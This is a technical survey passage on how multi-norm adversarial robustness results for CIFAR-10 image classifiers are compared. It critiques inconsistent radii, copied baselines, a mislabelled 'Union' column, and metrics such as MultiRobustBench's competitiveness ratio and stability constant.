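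Comparing Croce and Hein's APGD-only results with Jiang and Singh's AutoAttack results is probably much less of a problem than comparing PGD results with AutoAttack results.

Papers also use different numbers of test images. Sampling error alone could produce a three-point gap in accuracy under one norm between a test on 1,000 images and one on all 10,000.

### Architecture, extra data and training time

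A larger network can change some methods' averages more than others, so the ranking of methods on one architecture is weak evidence of their ranking on another. In the tables by Wang and colleagues, TRADES averages 49.2% over l-infinity and l2 on ResNet-18, below standard adversarial training at 50.7%. On WRN-32-10, a wide residual network, TRADES leads by 53.3% to 50.0%.

Extra training data can make an even larger difference. Jiang and Singh used RAMP with the TRADES loss to train a WideResNet-28-10 from scratch on CIFAR-10 alone, and reached a three-norm average of 53.7%. They also used RAMP to retrain a published l-infinity-robust network of the same architecture, whose creators had used extra data. They added 500,000 more images for the retraining and reached an average of 62.2%. The 8.5-point gap reflects the starting network as well as the added images, but it has little to do with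 multi-norm training, since both networks used RAMP. The original table marks the networks with extra data with an asterisk, which is easily lost when someone copies the numbers.

Training time also affects the comparison, even between networks that start from the same weights. When Jiang and Singh retrained an l-infinity-robust ResNet-18 for five epochs, RAMP's union accuracy was 43.6%, 0.5 points higher than E-AT's published figure of 43.1%. After fifteen epochs, the gap was 1.7 points, with RAMP at 44.9% and E-AT at 43.2%.

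### Copied baselines and retrained ones

Authors who want to compare their method with an older one can copy its published results or retrain it. Copied results reflect the original authors' tuning, but also their attacks and settings. Retraining lets authors use the same set-up for every method, though they may not get the best results from a method they didn't invent.

Jiang and Singh give both kinds of result for E-AT on WideResNet-28-10. The original code for that experiment was not public, so they wrote their own.

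| Network | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT, copied | 46.6 | 66.2 | 56.0 | 56.3 | 46.4 |
| E-AT, retrained | 44.2 | 64.9 | 54.9 | 54.7 | 44.0 |
| RAMP with the TRADES loss | 47.1 | 65.1 | 49.0 | 53.7 | 45.8 |

RAMP's union accuracy is 1.8 points higher than that of the retrained E-AT network but 0.6 points lower than the copied E-AT result. E-AT's average is higher than RAMP's in both comparisons.

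Copying can also introduce mistakes. In their table of retrained ResNet-18 networks, Jiang and Singh list the l-infinity-trained starting network with 38.5% union accuracy and 7.7% l1 accuracy, which is impossible because union accuracy can't exceed accuracy under any single norm. The network's average is 38.5%, so that figure was probably entered in the wrong column. The mistake makes RAMP look less effective, because retraining appears to raise union accuracy by about four points instead of the actual gain of about 35.

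Even standard adversarial training gives different results in different papers. For a ResNet-18 trained against l-infinity attacks at 8/255, Wang and colleagues report an AutoAttack accuracy of 44.4%, Jin and colleagues 47.1%, and Jiang and Singh 47.4%, a spread of three points with the same nominal method, norm, radius and attack.

### Generalist++ and a "Union" column that holds averages

One table in *Generalist++* combines several of these problems. The paper's method, Generalist, trains two or three copies of a network separately, each on its own task (clean images, l-infinity attacks or l2 attacks). A "global" network keeps a running average of the copies' weights. From epoch 75, the copies restart from the global weights every five epochs to keep them from drifting too far apart. Only the global network is kept at the end, and it is no larger than an ordinary network.

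Wang and colleagues define "Union" as the mean of the l-infinity and l2 accuracies under AutoAttack. They state this definition, but a reader who knows the usual meaning and goes straight to the tables will misread the column. The next table compares these means with the possible values of a true union over the two norms. The lower limit is the sum of the two robust accuracies minus clean accuracy. All networks are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10.

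| Method | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | Printed "Union" | Possible true union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.32 | 44.37 | 56.99 | 50.68 | 17.04 to 44.37 |
| AVG, l-infinity and l2 | 85.61 | 39.48 | 61.34 | 50.41 | 15.21 to 39.48 |
| MSD | 82.91 | 46.08 | 58.97 | 52.53 | 22.14 to 46.08 |
| E-AT | 72.68 | 34.98 | 55.70 | 45.34 | 18.00 to 34.98 |
| RMC | 82.00 | 48.32 | 55.57 | 51.95 | 21.89 to 48.32 |
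| Generalist, clean and l-infinity | 89.09 | 46.07 | 58.11 | 52.09 | 15.09 to 46.07 |
| Generalist, l-infinity and l2 | 86.94 | 46.24 | 65.09 | 55.67 | 24.39 to 46.24 |
| Generalist, all three tasks | 88.03 | 43.23 | 63.40 | 53.32 | 18.60 to 43.23 |

Every printed "Union" is higher than the true union could be. It exceeds the true union by at least 6.3 points for standard adversarial training and at least 10.9 points for AVG.

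The two-norm version of Generalist leads RMC by 3.7 points in the printed column, but the upper limit on union accuracy is 2.1 points higher for RMC. The possible ranges overlap, so the table doesn't show which network has the higher true union, though RMC probably does. In the RAMP comparison, union accuracy over three norms was never more than 1.7 points below l-infinity accuracy, and the gap would have been no larger without l1. If the same holds for these networks, their true unions are close to their l-infinity accuracies. The three-task version of Generalist would then fall from second place to sixth among the eight methods in the table, and RMC would rise from fifth to first.

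On WRN-32-10, the two-norm Generalist has the highest mean, at 60.68%, and the highest upper limit, at 53.29% compared with 50.00% for RMC. Its lead there is more likely to hold if the methods are compared by true union accuracy instead of the mean.

#### Errors in the column

Recalculating all 70 "Union" entries in the three main tables gives the printed value for 67. Two of the exceptions are off by 0.05 points. The third is the two-norm Generalist on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18. The paper prints 33.84%, but the mean of the two accuracies, 24.23% and 38.25%, is 31.24%. The method still leads the column with the corrected value, but its margin over MSD, the best competing method, shrinks from 4.9 points to 2.3.

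This check catches arithmetic errors in an average but not errors in the accuracies being averaged. For most of the WRN-32-10 networks on CIFAR-100, l2 accuracy is two to five points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. For two competing methods it is 13 or 14 points lower, at 21.04% and 21.20%. These may be typing errors, since a first digit of 3 instead of 2 would bring both into line with the rest. The check doesn't catch them because the printed means agree with these values.

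The text lists RAMP among the competing methods, but the tables call that method RMC and cite a paper on "robust mode connectivity" rather than the RAMP paper. The numbers also fit RMC better, since the listed l2 accuracy is 55.6%, eleven points below what Jiang and Singh report for RAMP with λ = 2. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about RAMP.

#### How the baselines fared

E-AT does badly in these tables, partly because Wang and colleagues test it on l2, which it never trains on, and leave out l1, which it does. This doesn't explain its low l-infinity accuracy, though. The next table sets their retrained baselines beside the results that Croce and Hein published for the same methods. (The published E-AT figures are for the equal-odds variant.)

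| Method | l-infinity, published | l-infinity, retrained | l2, published | l2, retrained | Mean, published | Mean, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 40.8 | 39.5 | 68.4 | 61.3 | 54.6 | 50.4 |
| MSD | 44.9 | 46.1 | 65.9 | 59.0 | 55.4 | 52.5 |
| E-AT | 42.7 | 35.0 | 67.5 | 55.7 | 55.1 | 45.3 |

All three retrained networks have much lower l2 accuracy than the published ones, and the retrained E-AT network is also almost eight points lower in l-infinity accuracy and about ten lower in clean accuracy. The two AVG networks aren't quite equivalent, because the retrained one was trained with two norms and the published one with three. The slightly different attacks are unlikely to explain gaps this large, since RAMP scored 66.6% in l2 under the full AutoAttack.

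The training recipe may be responsible. Wang and colleagues say they used each method's public code, but also that they trained all models for 120 epochs with the same optimiser settings. For ResNet-18, their weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, is seven times what Jiang and Singh used. Weight decay can't be the only cause, because E-AT does no better on WRN-32-10, where the two groups used similar values.

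Another result suggests that something went wrong with three baselines. Wang and colleagues also tested the ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10-P, a set of sequences of slightly altered images. With standard adversarial training, accuracy fell from 84.3% on clean images to 83.4% on CIFAR-10-P. It fell from 82.9% to 48.0% with MSD, from 72.7% to 37.4% with E-AT, and from 82.0% to 57.9% with RMC. It would be odd if training against more kinds of attack made networks so fragile under mild changes. One possible cause is a mismatch in how the images were scaled for these three networks, but the paper doesn't discuss the drop.

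Generalist's lead in the average over l-infinity and l2 disappears when the published figures replace the retrained ones. Its two-norm version has a mean of 55.67%, compared with 55.85% for MAX and 56.05% for RAMP with λ = 2. Both MAX and RAMP also have about 48% l1 accuracy. Nobody has published an l1 accuracy for Generalist, which never trains on l1 attacks. Croce and Hein's networks trained only in l-infinity or only in l2 had low l1 accuracy, so Generalist's union accuracy over the three norms may well be low.

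Its clean accuracy of 86.9% is still impressive. This is 4.8 points above RAMP's and 6.5 above MAX's, while the mean over the two norms is about the same for all three.

### S2O and its two sets of radii

Jin and colleagues use "union" in the usual sense, but their multi-norm table is hard to compare with other papers because its radii are unusual. They add S2O to RAMP at two settings. One uses a larger l2 radius, and its results appear in the discussion of clean accuracy above. The other keeps the usual l2 and l1 radii but reduces the l-infinity radius to 2/255. The averages here are calculated from the published accuracies.

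| Method | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT | 87.2 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 55.4 | 64.3 | 55.4 |
| MAX | 85.6 | 72.1 | 63.6 | 56.4 | 64.0 | 56.4 |
| RAMP | 86.3 | 73.3 | 64.9 | 59.1 | 65.8 | 59.1 |
| RAMP with S2O | 87.1 | 73.6 | 65.3 | 59.9 | 66.3 | 59.9 |

RAMP with S2O averages 66.3% in the easier test, 2.0 points above E-AT's 64.3% in the same test. Comparing that 66.3% with E-AT's 54.6% at the usual radii would inflate the lead to almost 12 points. Adding S2O to RAMP raises the average by 0.5 points and the union by 0.8. Jin and colleagues don't report variation between runs for these networks, so such small gains are hard to judge.

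The first three rows match Jiang and Singh's from-scratch results to the last digit. Jin and colleagues label the E-AT row with Croce and Hein's 2022 paper and the MAX row with Tramèr and Boneh's. Those papers introduced the methods, but the numbers come from networks that other people trained five years after MAX appeared and two years after E-AT.

The weakest norm is l1 at this setting but l-infinity at the usual radii, so the gain in union accuracy here is a poor guide to what S2O would add at those radii.

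### What RobustBench standardises

RobustBench removes many of these differences within a single norm. On CIFAR-10 it fixes the radius, runs AutoAttack on the whole test set, and lists each model's architecture and whether its training used extra data. Two l-infinity entries are therefore much easier to compare than two figures from separate papers. Papers with their own tables also use its conventions. For example, Wang and colleagues cite it for their CIFAR-10 radii and for testing on 5,000 ImageNet images.

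The lp rankings that Bunzel analysed are less useful for comparing robustness across norms than within one. They cover l-infinity and l2 separately, and a model in one ranking need not appear in the other. If a model appears in both, a reader can average its two totals but cannot calculate its union accuracy, because the rankings do not record which images failed in both norms.

RobustBench also distributes many of the trained networks. Anyone with enough computing time can attack them in all three norms, without copying baseline results or risking retraining the baselines badly.

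### Rebuilding a comparable figure

A reader with two published tables can often work out how much of a comparison is sound:

1. Note the norms, radii, attack, number of test images, architecture and extra data for each network. If the radii in a norm differ by more than rounding, leave that norm out, because no calculation can convert an accuracy from one radius to another. A network trained for unusual radii remains a poor match even in the other norms.
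2. Copy the separate robust accuracies and ignore the printed summary for the moment.
3. Keep only the norms that both papers tested, and take the mean of those accuracies for each network.
4. Calculate the limits on the true union. With k norms, it is at most the lowest accuracy, and at least the sum of the accuracies minus (k − 1) times clean accuracy, or zero if that is negative. If a printed "union" lies outside these limits, it is a different measure or an error.
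5. Find a method that appears in both papers, ideally standard adversarial training, and see how far its results differ. That difference is a rough guide to how much the set-ups matter. It shouldn't be subtracted as a correction, because another method may react differently to the same change.
6. Treat a gap between the two networks as evidence only if it is clearly larger than this difference and the sampling error.

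The two-norm Generalist and RAMP with λ = 2 both use a form of ResNet-18, trained from scratch without extra data. Both papers use AutoAttack and report robustness in l-infinity and l2 at the same radii, to within rounding. The means are 55.67% for Generalist and 56.05% for RAMP.

Generalist's true union accuracy over l-infinity and l2 lies between 24.4% and 46.2%. For RAMP, Jiang and Singh report a union accuracy of 44.0% over all three norms. Removing l1 can't lower it, so RAMP's two-norm union accuracy must lie between 44.0% and its l-infinity accuracy of 45.5%. This range falls entirely inside Generalist's, so the published figures don't show which method has the higher two-norm union accuracy.

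Standard adversarial training has l-infinity accuracies of 44.4% and 47.4% in the two papers. This 3.0-point difference is much larger than the 0.4-point gap between the two methods' two-norm averages, so the tables give no reason to prefer either method on that measure. The clean accuracies of standard adversarial training are almost identical, at 84.3% and 84.2%, which suggests that Generalist's 4.8-point lead in clean accuracy is real. Ranking the two methods over all three norms would require an l1 test of Generalist.

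## Other ways to summarise robustness across norms

A given accuracy is much harder to reach in some norms than in others. At the usual radii, a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training reaches about 48% in l-infinity, while most multi-norm networks exceed 65% in l2. The average does not account for this difference, and the union mostly reflects the hardest norm. Researchers have proposed other summaries that correct for difficulty, cover many radii, add attacks from outside the three norms, or use proven guarantees instead of measured accuracy.

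### The competitiveness ratio

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, divide a network's accuracy under each attack by the best accuracy achievable under that attack. They call the result the competitiveness ratio (CR), and either average it over a set K of attacks or take its lowest value:

$$\text{CR}_{\text{avg}}(h) = \frac{100}{|K|}\sum_{P \in K}\frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}, \qquad \text{CR}_{\text{worst}}(h) = 100 \times \min_{P \in K}\frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}$$

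Here acc(h, P) is the accuracy of network h under attack P, and acc\*(P) is the best accuracy any network could reach under P. That value is unknown, so Dai and colleagues use the mean accuracy of three ResNet-18s that they trained against P alone. In effect, the ratio compares a network's accuracy under P with that of networks trained only against P.

Croce and Hein published enough results to compare a multi-norm network with single-norm networks in all three norms. Their single-norm ResNet-18s reach robust accuracies of 48.1% in l-infinity, 68.7% in l2 and 59.5% in l1, each tested in the norm it was trained on. Their MAX network reaches 45.7%, 66.0% and 48.6%, which is 95.0%, 96.1% and 81.7% of the single-norm results. The average of these ratios is 90.9% and the lowest is 81.7%.

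The table gives the same calculation for all five multi-norm methods. The last column replaces the ResNet-18 references with Croce and Hein's larger single-norm networks (WideResNet-28-10), which reach 52.0%, 70.9% and 61.6%.

| Method | Average accuracy | Union accuracy | Average ratio | Lowest ratio | Lowest ratio, larger references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 54.2 | 40.4 | 91.5 | 84.6 | 78.3 |
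| AVG | 53.8 | 40.1 | 90.6 | 84.8 | 78.5 |
| MAX | 53.4 | 44.0 | 90.9 | 81.7 | 78.9 |
| MSD | 53.4 | 43.9 | 90.8 | 83.2 | 80.4 |
| E-AT | 54.2 | 42.4 | 91.7 | 89.1 | 82.7 |

AVG is ahead of MAX and MSD on average accuracy but behind both on the average ratio. It falls behind because it is weak in l-infinity, and dividing by the references makes a point of l-infinity accuracy count 1.43 times as much as a point of l2 accuracy (68.7/48.1). The gaps are only a few tenths of a point, so the three methods are nearly tied on both measures.

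The lowest ratio changes the ranking much more. MAX has the highest union accuracy of the five but comes last on the lowest ratio, because its l1 accuracy is so far below the specialist's. However, an attacker who had to pick one norm against MAX would pick l-infinity rather than l1, and MAX's 45.7% in l-infinity is the best result of the five.

With the larger references, MAX moves from last place to third, although the five networks are unchanged. The l-infinity reference rises by 8%, compared with 3% to 4% for the other two, which lowers the scores of SAT and AVG most. A network can also exceed its reference. After Croce and Hein retrained an l2-robust ResNet-18 with AVG, it reached 70.2% in l2, or 102% of the reference value.

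The order of operations also matters. Dai and colleagues define another version that takes the network's lowest accuracy first, then divides it by the lowest reference accuracy. MAX ranks first on this version, with 95.0%. If the accuracies and the references are each averaged before dividing, every network has the same denominator, so the ranking is the same as that of the plain average.

These ratios use only the total for each attack. They can't show whether a network fails on the same images in different norms, so they can't replace the union.

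### What MultiRobustBench found

Dai and colleagues used the ratio to build a public CIFAR-10 leaderboard, MultiRobustBench. It covers nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, which makes 180 attacks per model and 2,880 evaluations for the 16 models. Besides l-infinity, l2 and l1, the attacks are:

- ReColor, which shifts colours.
- StAdv and elastic attacks, which move pixels by small distances.
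- Two attacks that alter the image in its JPEG-compressed form, one with an l-infinity limit and one with an l1 limit.
- Attacks limited by LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's internal features, which matches human perception better than lp norms do.

The attack strengths reach 0.1 in l-infinity, 2.5 in l2 and 30 in l1, so 42 of the 60 lp attacks exceed the usual radii.

None of the 16 models was trained on every attack in the test. Six were trained on a single lp norm by standard methods, and five on all three norms (AVG, MAX, MSD and two versions of the method by Madaan and colleagues). Three used variation regularisation, which penalises a network when its outputs differ between two perturbed versions of an image. One used perceptual adversarial training, which uses LPIPS attacks, and one used manifold regularisation, which uses no adversarial examples.

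These are the top three entries of each ranking in the 2023 paper.

| Ranking | Model | Clean accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ratio | Madaan and colleagues, with extra data | 88.87 | 67.76 |
| Average ratio | l2 training with a million synthetic images | 91.79 | 65.44 |
| Average ratio | Madaan and colleagues | 81.45 | 63.54 |
| Lowest ratio | Variation regularisation with LPIPS attacks | 72.47 | 3.30 |
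| Lowest ratio | Perceptual adversarial training | 71.58 | 3.04 |
| Lowest ratio | Manifold regularisation | 72.14 | 2.47 |

Dai and colleagues conclude that defences have improved average robustness, but that every model does worse than random guessing in the worst case. The worst-case claim follows from the scores. Reference accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a lowest ratio of 3.30 means that some attack reduces the model's accuracy to 3.3% or less, while random guessing gives 10%. A classifier that labels every image "cat" would have a lowest ratio of at least 10, which would put it well ahead of every model in that ranking.

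The 16 models failed on the worst attacks because their training hadn't prepared them, not because those attacks are too strong for any network. ResNet-18s trained on the attack in question did at least 30 times as well as the leading model. Averaged over all 16 models, the two attacks that move pixels were the hardest, and the best model on elastic attacks had an average ratio of only 38.48 on them. So the worst-case finding probably mostly reflects attacks outside the three norms, and is little evidence of how well multi-norm training works within them.

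The evidence of progress on the average also needs care, because the two leading models are WideResNets with extra training data, while the references are ResNet-18s without it. Dai and colleagues wanted the score to capture gains from architecture, so a high score needn't come from a better way of training against several attacks.

In their training experiments, the two scores sometimes moved in opposite directions. An untrained network guesses at random, so it gets about 10% under any attack. In networks trained on l-infinity or l2, the average ratio generally rose with further training, but the lowest ratio dropped quickly within 50 epochs and stayed low. A million synthetic images raised the average ratio of an LPIPS-trained ResNet-18 to 69.14 without improving its lowest ratio. (Dai and colleagues call 69.14 a record, though they also say that these experiments used weaker lp attacks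 and aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard.)

Most of the computation goes into training the reference networks. Training three networks for each of 180 attacks would require 540 adversarial training runs of 100 epochs. At the 151 seconds per epoch that Croce and Hein measured for a ResNet-18, that would take over three months on one GPU, and most of the reference networks needed twice as many attack steps. Later users can reuse these networks. Testing takes less computation than the number of attacks suggests, because a binary search finds the weakest attack strength that breaks each image in about five tries instead of 20. The computation required still kept ImageNet off the leaderboard. Dai and colleagues planned to add new defences and attacks over time, but the 2023 scores include neither E-AT nor RAMP.

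### The stability constant

A defender may train for an l2 radius of 0.50 and then face an attack of 0.51. Accuracy should fall only slightly. Dai and colleagues measure this with a stability constant:

$$L_\alpha(h) = \max_{\substack{P_1 \in K_{\text{train}},\; P_2 \in K \\ 0 < |s(P_1) - s(P_2)| \le \alpha}} \frac{|\text{acc}(h,P_1) - \text{acc}(h,P_2)|}{|s(P_1) - s(P_2)|}$$

The set $K_{\text{train}}$ contains the attacks the network trained on, weaker versions of them, and the case of no attack. The difficulty s(P) is the error rate of the reference ResNet-18s trained on P, and α is 3 percentage points. A lower constant is better, and the constant is large if the network does well on an attack it trained on but badly on a similarly difficult one it didn't train on.

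The five models trained on all three norms have constants of 1,494 and 1,901 (the two by Madaan and colleagues), 1,803 (MSD), 2,145 (MAX) and 2,502 (AVG). Perceptual adversarial training has the highest constant on the leaderboard, 5,823.

Constants this large are a warning sign. Two accuracies can't differ by more than 100 points, so a constant of 5,823 requires two reference error rates less than 0.02 points apart, and random variation between training runs is usually many times larger. Retraining the references might put the same pair of attacks 0.2 points apart, which would reduce the quotient for that pair to a tenth of its value or less. Dai and colleagues found that reducing α to 1 point generally left the constants unchanged, as one would expect if nearly equal pairs determine them.

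Manifold regularisation's constant of only 1.75 isn't evidence of unusual stability, because the method trains on no attacks. $K_{\text{train}}$ therefore contains only the case of no attack, which leaves few comparisons to make. With α at 1 point, the constant is zero. Measuring how suddenly robustness falls is a reasonable aim, but the published constants are too sensitive to tiny differences to be used for ranking defences.

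### Robustness curves

A robustness curve plots accuracy against radius in one norm. It starts at clean accuracy and never rises. Unlike a single robust accuracy, it shows how much the result depends on the chosen radius.

Jiang and Singh's results happen to include the points for one such curve. They trained new networks for each set of radii, so their results at different radii usually come from differently trained networks. But E-AT never trains on l2 attacks, so changing only the l2 radius does not change its training. The value at 0.5 comes from Croce and Hein's equal-odds version of E-AT.

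| l2 radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT accuracy | about 83 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 47.3 | 25.5 |

The RAMP network that Jiang and Singh trained for an l2 radius of 1.5 has a clean accuracy of 74.4%. Its accuracy at a radius of 0.25 can't be higher than that, so E-AT is ahead there with 75.6%. At 1.5, RAMP is ahead by 37.2% to 25.5%. The two accuracy curves must therefore cross between these radii, and a researcher could put either network first by choosing the radius.

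Crossings are common because clean accuracy is the curve's value at radius zero. Two networks' curves in a norm therefore cross whenever one network has higher clean accuracy and the other has higher robust accuracy in that norm. In Croce and Hein's comparison, AVG has higher clean accuracy than MAX (84.6% against 80.4%) but lower robust accuracy in l-infinity at 8/255 (40.8% against 45.7%). If both curves were straight lines, they would cross at about 3.7/255. The two methods might have looked equally robust in l-infinity at 4/255, the radius Tramèr and Boneh used in 2019.

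A curve can also show that a result doesn't depend on the radius. Croce and Hein plotted l2 curves for an l2-trained network and for the multi-norm methods, and E-AT's curve was similar to the others across the radii. Its good l2 accuracy is therefore not limited to the usual radius of 0.5.

Minimum-norm attacks produce a whole curve in one run, so they need little extra compute. The results are harder to use, though, because three norms give three curves per network. Averaging over a curve gives a single number, but that number depends on the range of radii chosen, which the average alone doesn't show. E-AT's mean accuracy over the l2 radii in the table is about 66% if the range stops at 1.0 and 56% if it stops at 1.5.

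Separate curves also leave out the overlap between norms. The data behind them contain it, though, if someone keeps the smallest perturbation for each image. Let $r_p(i)$ be that size in norm p and $\epsilon_p$ the usual radius. Then

$$t(i) = \min_p \frac{r_p(i)}{\epsilon_p}$$

is the factor by which all three radii can be scaled before image i fails in some norm. The share of images with t(i) above 1 is the ordinary union accuracy, and plotting the share for other values gives a union curve. It still depends on the ratios between the three radii, which are a matter of convention.

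### Scores for unforeseen attacks

A defender can't train on an attack that nobody has invented yet. Researchers imitate this situation by testing on attacks that the network never saw in training. Kang and colleagues proposed a set of such attacks in 2019, with a score called UAR. As Dai and colleagues give it, UAR for one attack type adds up accuracy over several strengths ε and divides by the corresponding sum for specialists:

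$$\text{UAR} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{\epsilon}\text{acc}(h,\epsilon)}{\sum_{\epsilon}\text{acc}^*(\epsilon)}$$

The mean UAR over attack types is called mUAR. Suppose a network gets 80% under a weak version of an attack and 10% under a strong one, where specialists get 90% and 40%. Its UAR is 100 × 90/130, or 69.2. Its average competitiveness ratio is lower, at 56.9, because that average weights the ratios at the two strengths equally. Dai and colleagues object that mUAR weights every attack type equally, so differences in difficulty can still bias it. But their own average also weights the types equally, since each contributes 20 ratios.

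Jiang and Singh report plain accuracies without reference values. They tested WideResNet-28-10 networks on six attacks: changes to at most nine pixels (l0), fog, snow, striped Gabor noise, elastic distortion, and JPEG changes with an l-infinity limit. The table gives the average and union over the six, and the most damaging attack. The last column gives accuracy on images with non-adversarial damage such as blur. Winninghand is the corruption-resistant network mentioned earlier.

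| Network | Average of six | Union of six | Most damaging attack | Accuracy under it | Ordinary damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1-trained | 46.9 | 12.8 | snow | 22.9 | 78.2 |
| l2-trained | 47.5 | 16.2 | snow | 26.1 | 77.2 |
| l-infinity-trained | 46.2 | 19.1 | snow | 32.9 | 73.4 |
| Winninghand | 42.7 | 0.0 | JPEG | 0.0 | 91.1 |
| E-AT | 49.4 | 21.9 | snow | 35.3 | 71.5 |
| MAX | 49.6 | 24.4 | snow | 35.4 | 71.0 |
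| RAMP | 50.9 | 26.1 | snow | 40.2 | 75.5 |

Of the seven models, Winninghand is by far the most robust to accidental corruption, but it has the lowest average and union accuracy under adversarial attack. Robustness to accidental corruption is therefore a poor predictor of adversarial robustness.

The average and the union also rank the single-norm networks differently. The l-infinity-trained network has the lowest average of the three but the highest union. On ResNet-18, MAX and RAMP have almost the same average, at 50.3% and 50.5%, but their unions are 20.6% and 25.9%.

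Failures overlap much less here than among the three norms. RAMP's lowest accuracy under any single attack is 40.2%, but its union accuracy is 26.1%, a gap of 14 points. For the multi-norm ResNet-18s trained from scratch at the usual radii, the gap never exceeded 1.7 points. MultiRobustBench's worst-case score uses only the most damaging attack, so it may well overestimate how many images would survive an attacker who can choose any attack on the list for each image.

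Unforeseen-attack scores also depend heavily on the attack strengths chosen, which no convention fixes. Croce and Hein ran the same six types of attack on WideResNet-28-10 networks, but allowed changes to 18 pixels instead of nine, doubled the JPEG limit and used a much larger setting for fog. Their l-infinity-trained network scored 7.3% in l0 and 5.1% under the JPEG attack, compared with 55.5% and 33.4% for Jiang and Singh's. Over the six attacks it averages 32.7% and E-AT averages 42.5%, a lead of 9.8 points for E-AT, compared with 3.2 points under Jiang and Singh's settings. The networks aren't necessarily identical, but the stronger attacks probably account for most of the difference.

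Computing plain accuracies takes one attack run per attack type, while UAR also requires specialist networks. Neither can measure robustness to truly unknown attacks, because once a list of test attacks is public, researchers can choose defences that do well on it, and the attacks are no longer strictly unforeseen.

### Certified accuracy

Every accuracy under attack so far is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might break more images. Certified accuracy is a lower bound. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation in the ball changes the network's answer for a given image, and certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with such a proof. For the union, an image needs a proof in every norm. The true union accuracy then lies between the two figures:

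$$\text{certified union} \;\le\; \text{true union} \;\le\; \text{measured union}$$

Suppose that 440 of 1,000 images survive every attack and 250 of them are proven robust in all three norms. The true union accuracy is then between 25% and 44%. Each of the 190 undecided images is either robust, but the proof method is too weak to show it, or vulnerable to a perturbation that the attacks missed.

The measured union can overstate robustness if the attack in even one norm is too weak to expose a fragile network. The certified union can understate it, since a weak proof method in one norm can reduce the figure to zero for a robust network. Comparing one paper's certified union with another's measured union would therefore be biased against the certified network.

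For a neural network, proofs of robustness at the usual l1 and l-infinity radii guarantee l2 robustness only up to the radius of 0.22 calculated earlier. To cover the usual l2 radius of 0.5 without a separate l2 proof, both proofs would have to hold at about 2.3 times the usual radii, or 27.5 in l1 and 18/255 in l-infinity.

Croce and Hein earlier developed a training penalty, based on the geometry of the balls, that makes it possible to prove robustness in several norms. In 2022 they wrote that it works only for small networks and relatively small radii, so for the larger networks compared here they used adversarial training and measured accuracy instead. A certificate also covers only specific norms and radii, so proofs in all three norms would guarantee nothing against an elastic or JPEG attack whose changes fall outside the three balls.
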